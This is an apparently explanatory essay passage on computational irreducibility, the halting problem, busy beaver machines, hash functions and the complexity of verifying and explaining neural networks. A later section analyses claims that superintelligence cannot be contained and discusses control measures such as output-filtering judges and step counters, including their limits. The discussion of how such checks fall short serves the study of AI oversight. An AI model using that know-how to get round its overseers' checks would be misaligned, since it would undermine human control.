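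Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no program can run faster than the best simulation of an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. By definition, a program that did so would produce each rᵢ along the way. Running the fixed procedure after each one would recover every row with negligible extra work. The result would be a full simulation faster than the best one, which is impossible.

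Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process meets the definition. Their candidates include the nth prime number, Rule 30, Rule 110 and the logistic map computed with a limited number of digits. They include the logistic map because its formula describes exact numbers and cannot reproduce a computer's rounding errors.

Irreducibility allows constant-factor speedups, including those from faster hardware. A forecaster whose computer runs Rule 30 a thousand times faster than someone else's will know the result first, but if Rule 30 is irreducible, the faster computer still has to do the same work.

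Natal and Al-saadi found a speed-up that works for every one-dimensional automaton and grows slowly with n. A cell's value depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and 2k + 1 cells k steps earlier. A programmer can therefore prepare a table of all the possible cases and use it to compute only every kth row. Each additional step makes the table four times as large, so k can grow only in proportion to log n, and the total time falls from about n² to n²/log n. For Rule 30, a table that skips 27 steps at a time would occupy 4.5 petabytes, and the program would need about 60 years to overtake a well-written ordinary one. Whether an automaton can be predicted faster than by running it depends on what counts as a step. Natal and Al-saadi count a table look-up as one operation, while Zwirn and Delahaye count the moves of a Turing machine, a much simpler model of a computer,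 so the two results do not directly conflict.

### What mathematicians have proved

The strongest theorems concern Rule 110. Under this rule, a white cell copies its right-hand neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row on a repeating background. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it can do so with reasonable efficiency, and that predicting it is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that computers can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. If many processors working at once could predict Rule 110 dramatically faster, they could do the same for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which few theorists believe is possible.

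Universality also rules out a shortcut as fast as Rule 90's that works for every starting row. Such a shortcut would let exponentially long computations finish quickly, but by the time hierarchy theorem, some problems require exponential time. This is worst-case hardness, which concerns the hardest instances. It doesn't show that any particular starting row is hard to predict, and it still allows a smaller saving, such as n steps instead of n².

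Researchers disagree about whether universality makes Rule 110 irreducible. Navot Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), call it the only elementary automaton proven irreducible, because it is universal. Zwirn and Delahaye still list it only as a candidate. They consider only the pattern that grows from one black cell, and universality doesn't establish how hard that pattern is to predict.

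Even less is known about Rule 30. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists its universality as an unsolved problem. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $10,000 for answering each of three questions about the centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. All three were still open in October 2026.

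*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) makes some progress on the first. It proves that no column settles permanently on one colour if the pattern starts with a finite, nonzero number of black cells. If a column stayed black, the rule would force the column to its left to stay white. If a column stayed white, the row would need black cells at every odd distance to the left from some point on. Neither case can occur, because a pattern that starts with finitely many black cells has only finitely many at every step. An older theorem by Erica Jen shows that at most one column of such a pattern can become periodic. Nobody has ruled out that the centre column is that exception and ends up forever repeating a pattern that contains both colours.

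A yes to the third prize question would prove less than full irreducibility. Running the rule to row one billion takes about 10¹⁸ cell updates. A method that needed only a billion steps would be a huge shortcut, but the answer to the question would still be yes. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) discusses the question but gives no lower bound on the work needed to compute a chosen centre cell.

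A more limited result concerns machines that read the binary digits of n one at a time. Their only memory is which of a fixed number of internal states they are in. Lucas's test for Rule 90 can work this way with very few states. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) used the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column to prove that any such machine that computes the column, starting with the last digit of n, needs at least 8,191 states. The proof does not rule out larger machines or any other kind of shortcut.

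Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, ask whether Wolfram's principle describes systems or only our knowledge of them, and favour the second reading. That reading is safer for Rule 30. Decades of failure to find a shortcut are evidence that none exists, but people have found many other algorithms only after long searches.

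### Predicting the outline

Physicists seldom want to know the position of every molecule in a gas. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore asked whether an irreducible automaton might still be predictable if one ignored the details. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, ran the rule for N steps, and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They accepted a coarse description only if, for every starting row, coarsening the row and then running the coarse rule gave exactly the same result as running the original rule and then coarsening.

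They found such a description for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces a seemingly random pattern. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a cell is black after t steps only if it and the t cells on each side all started black.

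The prediction is exact, but it covers very little of what Rule 146 does. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black. The probability that a coarse cell is black falls to 1 in 512 after one coarse step and 1 in 32,768 after two. The coarse picture soon becomes almost completely white, while the original pattern can remain irregular. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

For Rule 110, the simplest coarse description is even less informative. The rule can never produce the block 01010, so Israeli and Goldenfeld coloured that block black and every other block white, which makes the coarse picture entirely white after one step. They acknowledge that this is trivial. Their other coarse versions of Rule 110 kept most of the detail. With blocks of eleven cells, they could reduce the 2,048 possible patterns by only 463. They also constructed an automaton in which every cell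 carries a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Someone who needs only the digits can predict them easily. This proves that an irreducible system can have a useful predictable part, though here the letters and digits evolve independently.

Rule 30 is among the 16 rules that resisted coarse-graining, and Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the chance of finding some coarse description approaches 1 as the blocks get larger. But a coarse description can be as trivial as the all-white picture of Rule 110, so it may not answer the forecaster's question.

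### How good does a prediction have to be?

Tabatabaei Ghomi makes a more general argument about irreducibility, which some philosophers, including Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman, have used to define emergence. On their view, a large-scale phenomenon is emergent if no observer, however powerful, could predict it without simulating the process that leads to it. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility rules out prediction only if predictions are held to standards that no science meets.

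Tabatabaei Ghomi considers the possible meanings of irreducibility. If it means that no single algorithm can predict the fate of every starting state, a forecaster may still have good methods for many of them. If it means that no program's running time grows more slowly than the simulation's, as in Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem, the guarantee holds only in the long run. He gives the example of a population of bacteria that doubles every generation. Adding the new bacteria one by one takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions, while doubling the total takes only n steps. Yet a badly written doubling program can be slower than one-by-one addition for about the first ten generations. If irreducibility means that exact prediction is intractable, a quick approximation may be good enough. A coarse description of the system may also be predictable when the full one isn't.

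He adds that actual predictions come in degrees. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which in his version runs from 0 for complete confidence in the right outcome to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong one. If two forecasters each call six of ten rainy days correctly, the one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66, which is worse. No scientific forecast is perfectly precise, certain and unlimited in time. If prediction required all three, every natural phenomenon would be unpredictable, and calling something emergent would be uninformative. Under a weaker standard, irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability.

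This shows that "irreducible" doesn't imply "unpredictable", but it doesn't show that every irreducible system has predictable features anyone would care about. Tabatabaei Ghomi says that irreducibility, however defined, is lost in a coarse-grained view, but his example is the all-white picture of Rule 110, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse version of Rule 30 in their search. Some questions also have no approximate answer. For example, the centre cell of Rule 30 at row one billion is either black or white. A forecaster who gives each colour a 50% chance scores 0.5, and the only known way to do reliably better is to compute the cell.

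Averages can be easier to predict than individual cells. Suppose Rule 30 starts from a row of fair coin tosses. Changing the starting cell t places to the left of a given position always changes the cell at that position after t steps, because the rule combines that starting cell's influence with the others only by XOR. Every later cell is therefore black with probability exactly one half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata* also states this result, but its proof uses the false lemma that a fair coin XORed with anything remains fair; XORed with itself, it always gives 0. Wolfram's second prize question is whether black and white cells are also equally common on average in the center column of the pattern that grows from one black cell, where nothing is random.

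Wolfram allows that irreducible systems can be predicted in some respects. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that *A New Kind of Science* grants them some "superficial reducibility", without clearly distinguishing it from genuine reducibility. In later writings, Wolfram calls the exceptions pockets of reducibility and argues that every irreducible system has infinitely many. His thesis therefore applies to particular questions about a system, since one feature may have a shortcut even if another does not.

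Rule 30 has such pockets along its edges. In the five rows above, the cell just inside the right-hand edge runs 1, 0, 1, 0 from row 1 onwards. It will alternate forever because each new value is the previous one XOR 1, so at row one trillion it will be white. *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* reports that every diagonal parallel to that edge repeats, with a period that is a power of two. *Diagonal Bases* shows that once a compact description of a diagonal has been worked out, the effort of finding its nth cell grows only with the number of digits in n. The centre column, however, moves one diagonal further from the edge with every row, so it crosses each diagonal only once. It crosses the 54th at about row 54, but that diagonal repeats only every 4,194,304 rows.

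## What can no general method tell us about a program or a network?

We can find the billionth cell of Rule 30's centre column by running the rule, even if there is no shortcut. But if a program has run for a year without finishing, it may stop tomorrow or never, and another year of waiting may not settle which. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop.

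Suppose a program H takes the text of any program, along with an input for it, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When someone runs D on D's own text, H's output about that run is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

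A question is undecidable only when it covers a whole class of systems and no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Undecidability doesn't mean that nobody can know whether D stops. For any one program and input, either "stops" or "runs forever" is correct, so one of two one-line programs prints the correct answer, even if nobody knows which one.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs, if anything, for each input. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. One example is the property of ever printing a swear word. For any program P and input x, a programmer can write a new program that runs P on x, discards P's output and then prints a swear word. The new program prints the swear word exactly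 when P stops on x, so an algorithm that could check any program for swearing would solve the halting problem.

The theorem still allows many kinds of check. An algorithm can count a program's lines, because they are a property of its text and not of its behaviour. It can find out whether a program prints a swear word within its first million steps on a given input by running it for that long. A checker can also never give a wrong answer, provided that it sometimes outputs "don't know".

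### Busy beavers

It can be very hard to tell whether even a tiny program will halt. The smallest examples are Turing machines, in which a head with n possible states moves along an endless tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or halts the machine. A five-state machine has only ten rules. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take on a blank tape before halting. This number, S(n), is called a busy beaver number.

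No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state machine ever halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never halts.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted a year later that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof goes through 181,385,789 machines and establishes whether each one halts. Coq, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, verified all of it.

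The halting machines were easy, since a computer can run 47 million steps in a moment. The collaboration had to prove that the others run forever. Most of these proofs use a set of configurations (each consisting of the tape's contents plus the head's position and state) that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and can't be left under the machine's rules. The proof doesn't need to track the machine's exact path within the set, just as a bystander avoiding a double pendulum needs to know only how far it can reach. Every general technique failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for anyone to have found the pattern by plain simulation.

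We know whether each five-state machine halts when it starts on a blank tape. The halting problem is undecidable for the class of all machines, but people can solve it for a smaller class such as this one.

The six-state case is much harder. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, an anonymous contributor called mxdys found a six-state machine in June 2025 that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The number in the record is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower, and the height of that second tower is a third tower, of eight tens. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even the 2022 record had more digits than the universe has atoms.

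On 30 October 2026, it was still unknown whether 608 essentially different six-state machines ever halt. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 1½, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, and so on. It halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as in a series of coin tosses, this becomes less and less likely as the sequence goes on, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. But nobody can prove this, because we don't know how to rule out an extremely unusual run of odd numbers. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about a similar sequence.

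With more states, a machine can test a mathematical conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine checks the even numbers one by one and halts if it finds an exception, so anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The proof of that hypothesis in November 2026, found with AI, therefore showed that this machine runs forever, but it brought us no closer to knowing S(744).

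A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, the axioms can't prove that it never halts. A machine with 372 states is enough to do the same for the weaker axioms of ordinary arithmetic, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026). Stronger axioms can settle whether either machine halts, so neither machine's future is unknowable under all assumptions.

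### A particle with an undecidable future

A physical system can have the same problem. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle bouncing without friction among fixed mirrors can carry out the steps of a Turing machine.

The particle's position stores the tape. Each time round, the particle crosses a square at a point with coordinates x and y between 0 and 1. In binary, the digits of x are the tape from the head rightwards, and the digits of y are the tape to the left of the head, nearest cell first. Moving the head one cell to the right means taking the first digit off x and putting it at the front of y. If x is 0.101 and y is 0.01, they become 0.01 and 0.101. This doubles x and drops the whole part, and halves y and adds ½ if the moved digit was a 1. Curved mirrors can stretch the particle's possible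 positions in one direction and squeeze them in the other in this way. Different parts of the square correspond to different states and symbols, so where the particle crosses determines which mirrors it hits next, and those mirrors apply the appropriate rule.

One region of the square represents the halting state, so deciding whether the particle ever enters that region from a given starting point means solving the halting problem. No algorithm can do that in every case.

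Doubling x also doubles any error in it, as in the logistic map, so this motion is chaotic as well. A forecaster with the exact starting state and exact arithmetic could follow ordinary chaos for as long as they liked, and could also calculate the position of Moore's particle after a million trips. But they would have no general method for finding out what the particle will *never* do.

The result depends on infinitely many exact digits, which no real particle has. If the square were a metre wide, knowing the position to within an atom's width would give about 33 binary digits, or 33 cells of tape on each side. Real computers are finite too. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so if it receives no further input and runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it has repeated a state and will never halt. This makes its halting problem decidable, but nobody could carry out the method,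 because even for a megabit of memory the number of steps has more than 300,000 digits.

### Questions that take too long

For finite systems, the obstacle is computing time. Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as practical if it takes polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n². P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class in which every "yes" has some evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

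A standard example is circuit satisfiability. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, like the logic in a computer chip, and the problem is to determine whether any setting of its input switches makes its output 1. A program can check a single setting quickly. But with 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all.

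Circuit satisfiability is also NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and a polynomial-time program can translate any other problem in NP into it. If anyone found a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem, all of NP would be in P. Most theorists believe no such algorithm exists, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it.

NP-completeness is a kind of worst-case hardness. Engineers routinely use satisfiability programs on problems with millions of variables, because practical problems tend to have structure that these programs can exploit. Anyone who needs a problem that is hard nearly every time has to build it on purpose.

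### Programs built to be unpredictable

Cryptographers do this when they design a hash function, a short program that turns any file into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, outputs 256 bits. Its code is public, fits on about a page and uses no random numbers. It mixes the file's bits through many rounds of simple operations, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the output bits.

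Running a hash program once quickly gives the hash of a file, but it is hard to work backwards from a hash to a file, or to say anything useful about a hash without computing it. The best published method for finding a file whose hash begins with 20 zero bits is to try about a million files. Matching all 256 bits would take about 10⁷⁷ tries. A person can understand every line of the program and still have no practical way to answer a simple question about it, such as which file produces a given hash.

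Nobody has proved that finding a file with a given hash is hard. Checking a proposed file is easy, so the search belongs to NP, and if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time method would exist for reversing any hash function. (Strictly, this concerns families of functions whose outputs can be arbitrarily long, since P and NP describe how work grows with input size.) A proof that hash functions are hard to reverse would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. The converse doesn't follow, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and still easy for most of the outputs a hash function produces.

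Cryptographers trust a hash function mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. That is decent evidence, but it is sometimes misleading. Finding two files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, should have taken about 2⁸⁰ tries. In 2017 researchers in Amsterdam and at Google did it with the equivalent of about 2⁶³.

SHA-1 also figures in a long-running mystery about the digital signatures that protect much of the web. The US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for these signatures in 2000. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation, and the designers had derived one number in each equation by hashing a 20-byte "seed". The hash kept them from choosing a convenient number and working back to a seed. A dishonest designer could still have tried seed after seed until one gave a curve with a secret weakness.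 People continued to suspect this because the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best story anyone had, that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

People who looked for the joke never found it. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds had come from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. This generator keeps one number x and replaces it at each step with the remainder of 25,214,903,917x + 11 after division by 2⁴⁸. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the finding by reimplementing the procedure. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd candidate the generator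 produces when started from the clock value for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

These bytes, which had looked patternless for a quarter of a century, came from one line of arithmetic and the time of day. Like the outputs of Turing's small number program in Manchester, they were unpredictable only to people who didn't know the method. Once someone has guessed the generator, an ordinary computer can try every second in a two-year period, about 63 million in all.

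The same count makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda made the generous assumption that the NSA could choose any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, which gives about a billion (2³⁰) options. The best-known scheme for planting a weak curve needed a choice among 2⁷⁰. However, the designers skipped about half of the seeds that seem to have been valid, and nobody knows why.

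Some of the assumptions beneath cryptography have since weakened. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used a Claude model to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a cut-down version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing was good because the internet was already changing its standards, unless AI undermines "all of our hard problems altogether" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but they named no algorithms and said that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected.

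Those systems didn't become easier to break in 2026. They had been easier all along than people believed.

### Checking a network

One pass through a feedforward network, in which signals move only from input to output, takes a fixed number of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so it always halts. Questions about the network's behavior across all inputs are also decidable, because an input of L bits has only 2ᴸ possible values, though trying them all is infeasible for even a modest-sized image.

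In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues asked whether any input within given limits can make a network produce an output within given limits. If the output limits describe dangerous outputs, a "no" proves that no input within the input limits produces one. They considered networks in which each unit is either on, passing its total along unchanged, or off, replacing a negative total with zero. Once the on/off pattern is specified, the question reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP, because a computer can use the pattern to check a "yes" in polynomial time.

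Checking ReLU networks is NP-complete because they can imitate logic gates. If x and y are 0 or 1, then 1 − x is NOT x, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) is x OR y. A network can copy any Boolean circuit this way, with a small addition that keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for checking networks would therefore also solve circuit satisfiability. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even with a single hidden layer.

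Checking whether any input can make a digital circuit misbehave is an NP-complete problem too. Katz's team tested their program on 45 small networks for a system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. The program proved many of the desired properties, found violations of others, and ran out of time on a few. It succeeded as often as it did because it could rule out huge numbers of patterns at once. Large language models are vastly bigger, though, and few people could write down limits that describe a dangerous paragraph.

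### Explaining a network

People often say that simple models are easier to explain than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) made this claim precise in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* by asking how much computation various explanations require.

Suppose a model accepts or rejects loan applications based on 50 yes-or-no answers. A rejected applicant may want to know the smallest number of answers that would have to change to reverse the decision. A linear model adds up a weight for each "yes" and compares the total with a threshold, so a program can make the most effective changes first. A decision tree checks one answer after another until it reaches an endpoint that accepts or rejects the application, so a program can count how many answers would have to change to reach each accepting endpoint. Both methods take polynomial time, but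 for a network with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete.

The applicant could also ask for the smallest set of answers that would have caused the rejection whatever the other answers were. Finding this set is easy for linear models but NP-complete for decision trees. For networks it is probably harder than anything in NP, because even checking a proposed set means confirming that no combination of the remaining answers would lead to acceptance. If the applicant instead fixes some answers and asks how many ways of filling in the rest would lead to acceptance, the question is easy for trees and hard for linear models. Neither linear models nor trees are always easier to explain than the other, but networks were at least as hard as both on every question.

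This supports the common view, but the comparison measures work relative to the size of the model, and different models may need very different sizes to do the same job. A small network can compute whether the number of "yes" answers among 50 is odd, but a decision tree for the same task needs a separate endpoint for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of answers. That is about a quadrillion endpoints, too many for the tree to explain much.

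One way to explain a network from the inside is to find what interpretability researchers call a circuit, a part of the network that produces some behaviour on its own. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham found that many versions of this search are intractable, including searches for the smallest circuit. Many stay intractable even when an approximate answer would do, but some more modest searches are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

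These theorems also describe the worst case. They cover networks that someone has wired up to encode a hard logic puzzle, and training may rarely or never produce networks like that. The difficulty extends beyond networks. Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that finding the shortest equivalent of a logical formula, written as an OR of ANDs, belongs to the same class of problems, which are probably harder than those in NP. If the usual assumptions such as P ≠ NP hold, the network theorems rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to explain every possible network. Researchers have to find out by trying whether they can explain the networks that people actually train.

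### When a network runs in a loop

A chatbot runs its network once for each word. Each run halts, but the reply ends only when the network produces a special end marker or the surrounding software cuts it off. With a length limit, the whole process always halts. Even without one, a model whose input is limited to the last 1,000 words, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has at most about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. If the software always picks the highest-scoring word, the text must eventually end or start repeating in a loop, so whether the reply ends is still decidable in principle.

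Undecidability requires unlimited memory. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a network that feeds its outputs back into itself can simulate any Turing machine if its units can hold numbers with unlimited digits. Like Moore, they stored the machine's tape in the digits. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with fixed weights can also simulate any Turing machine when ordinary software lets it read and write to an external memory. AI agents, which work in loops and keep notes in files, are close to this setup. If such an agent had unlimited storage and time, no algorithm could decide, for every possible set of starting notes, whether the agent would ever take a certain action.

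The same is true of a laptop with an unlimited disk and a Python interpreter. The unlimited memory and the loop make the question undecidable, whether or not the loop contains a neural network.

### Does undecidability make AI uncontrollable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued that the halting problem makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Their proof, first posted in 2016, resembles the swearing example. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program will harm humans when run on any given input. For any Turing machine T and input I, a programmer could write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. This program is harmful exactly if T halts on I, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues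 then assume that a superintelligence can run any program, and conclude that nobody can contain it.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. It shows that no algorithm can classify every program, whereas a developer only needs to know about the one program, or the few, that they have chosen to build. The same proof works if "harms humans" becomes "deletes the user's photographs", and nobody infers that photo software is uncontrollable. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees and come to no great harm, though they doubt that this would hold for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a machine might be able to do rather than on the theorem.

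Their definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act in every other case. Without the second condition, containment is easy to compute, since the strategy could block everything. A useful strategy would allow whatever it can show to be safe and block the rest, though this would stop some harmless actions. Co-author Iyad Rahwan called the containment algorithm "unusable" in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release on the paper. The algorithm would be usable if the operator treated the lack of an answer after an hour as a "no".

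Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a harm checker must simulate the program it checks. The busy beaver proofs are counterexamples, since they establish that a machine never halts, and do so without following it forever. Alfonseca and colleagues mention formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, but set it aside, arguing that a superintelligence would need a language that can express any program. But a programmer can write simple, checkable programs in such a language too. The argument has more force against a machine that must run any program a user supplies, with no limit on time or memory. No perfect advance check exists for that machine, which is a good reason not to build it that way.

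Rice's theorem may not cover traits such as harmfulness or intelligence, although Alfonseca's team says it does. The theorem concerns only what a program outputs for each input, and the same output can be harmless on a screen and fatal when it controls a pump. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes the team's use of the theorem. The proof from the halting problem doesn't depend on this point.

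*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws an even stronger conclusion from the theorems of Gödel and Turing: any sufficiently powerful AI model will show "irreducible and unpredictable behavior". This confuses what a system can do with what it will do. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but if it starts from a row of white cells, every cell stays white forever.

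Within weeks of the containment paper, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that its argument doesn't preclude practical work on safety. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) went further in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* and proposed a way around the theorem. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always meets a given standard, but they stress the word "arbitrary". Developers could start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which would produce an unlimited number of systems that come with proofs.

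Melo and colleagues' main example is a filter that can be added to any model that always halts. A "judge" program decides whether the model's output is acceptable for a given input. If it isn't, the filter replaces it with a stock answer that the judge accepts. Every output of the combined system therefore passes the judge, no matter what happens inside the model. For agents that run in loops, they recommend a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

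This is a sound reply to the impossibility claim, but it achieves less than the word "resolve" in the title suggests. A decidable question can still take too much computation to answer, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, and checking 2ᴸ inputs one by one is infeasible. Halting is also neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, since a program can do damage in its first second and then stop, or run forever and provably print nothing but zeros. The guarantee comes from the proof or the filter, and a forced stop mainly ensures that the judge has an output to evaluate.

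The filter also depends on the accuracy of the judge. For a model that outputs a probability, the judge only has to check that the number lies between 0 and 1. For a model that gives medical advice or writes software, somebody would have to write a program that recognises every harmful answer, including those that are harmful only in combination with later ones. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main difficulty in practice, and they do not solve it.

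## Why do ordinary programs surprise the people who write them?

The judge in Melo and colleagues' filter would be a program, and programs often surprise the people who write them. For about nine years, the standard library of the programming language Java contained a faulty binary search, a method that finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle one and discarding the half that can't contain it. The code found the middle position by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, and any larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the search could fail on lists of more than about a billion entries. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the code, had followed a textbook version that came with a proof of correctness, but the proof assumed that two positive numbers have a positive sum. Bloch knew how Java adds and what his code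 did, but he hadn't put the two facts together, and for years hardly anyone had a list long enough to reveal the problem.

### When small changes have large effects

Bridges seldom surprise engineers the way programs surprise programmers, because a slightly heavier lorry makes the deck sag only slightly more. The software engineer David Parnas explained this difference when he resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that continuous functions describe most traditional machines, so small changes in input cause small changes in output. As long as the parts stay within their normal range, such a system "can contain no hidden surprises". Older switching equipment wasn't continuous, but it had so few states that engineers could test them all.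 Computer chips have far too many states for that, but they consist largely of copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each kind thoroughly. Software is discontinuous, has even more states and rarely repeats its structure, so none of these methods works for it.

Continuous systems can also surprise people, so "no hidden surprises" is too strong. The angle of a double pendulum one second after release is a continuous function of its starting angle, but at the growth rate that Shinbrot and colleagues measured, a tiny difference grows about 1,800-fold in that second. A steel column under a growing load barely moves until it suddenly buckles. Engineers keep structures safe by choosing designs in which small changes have small effects and by keeping loads well below thresholds they can calculate, but programmers usually have no equivalent of a safe load.

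The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra drew the same contrast in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). If a hammer works on the smallest and largest nails in a box, it is reasonable to trust it with all the sizes in between. In a program, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, and a program that works on two inputs may still fail on the inputs between them. The standard codes for * and + differ in one bit. If that bit changes in the text of a shop's program, the program may calculate the price of 300 items at $20 each as $320 instead of $6,000. During a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a computer gave one candidate 4,096 votes too many. That number is 2¹², and investigators who found no fault in the program concluded that a bit in memory had probably flipped by itself.

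Turing thought discrete machines were the predictable ones, and he and Dijkstra can both be right. Turing meant physical errors too small to change the machine's state. A flipped bit does change the state, and so does a programmer's typing mistake, which the machine stores exactly as typed.

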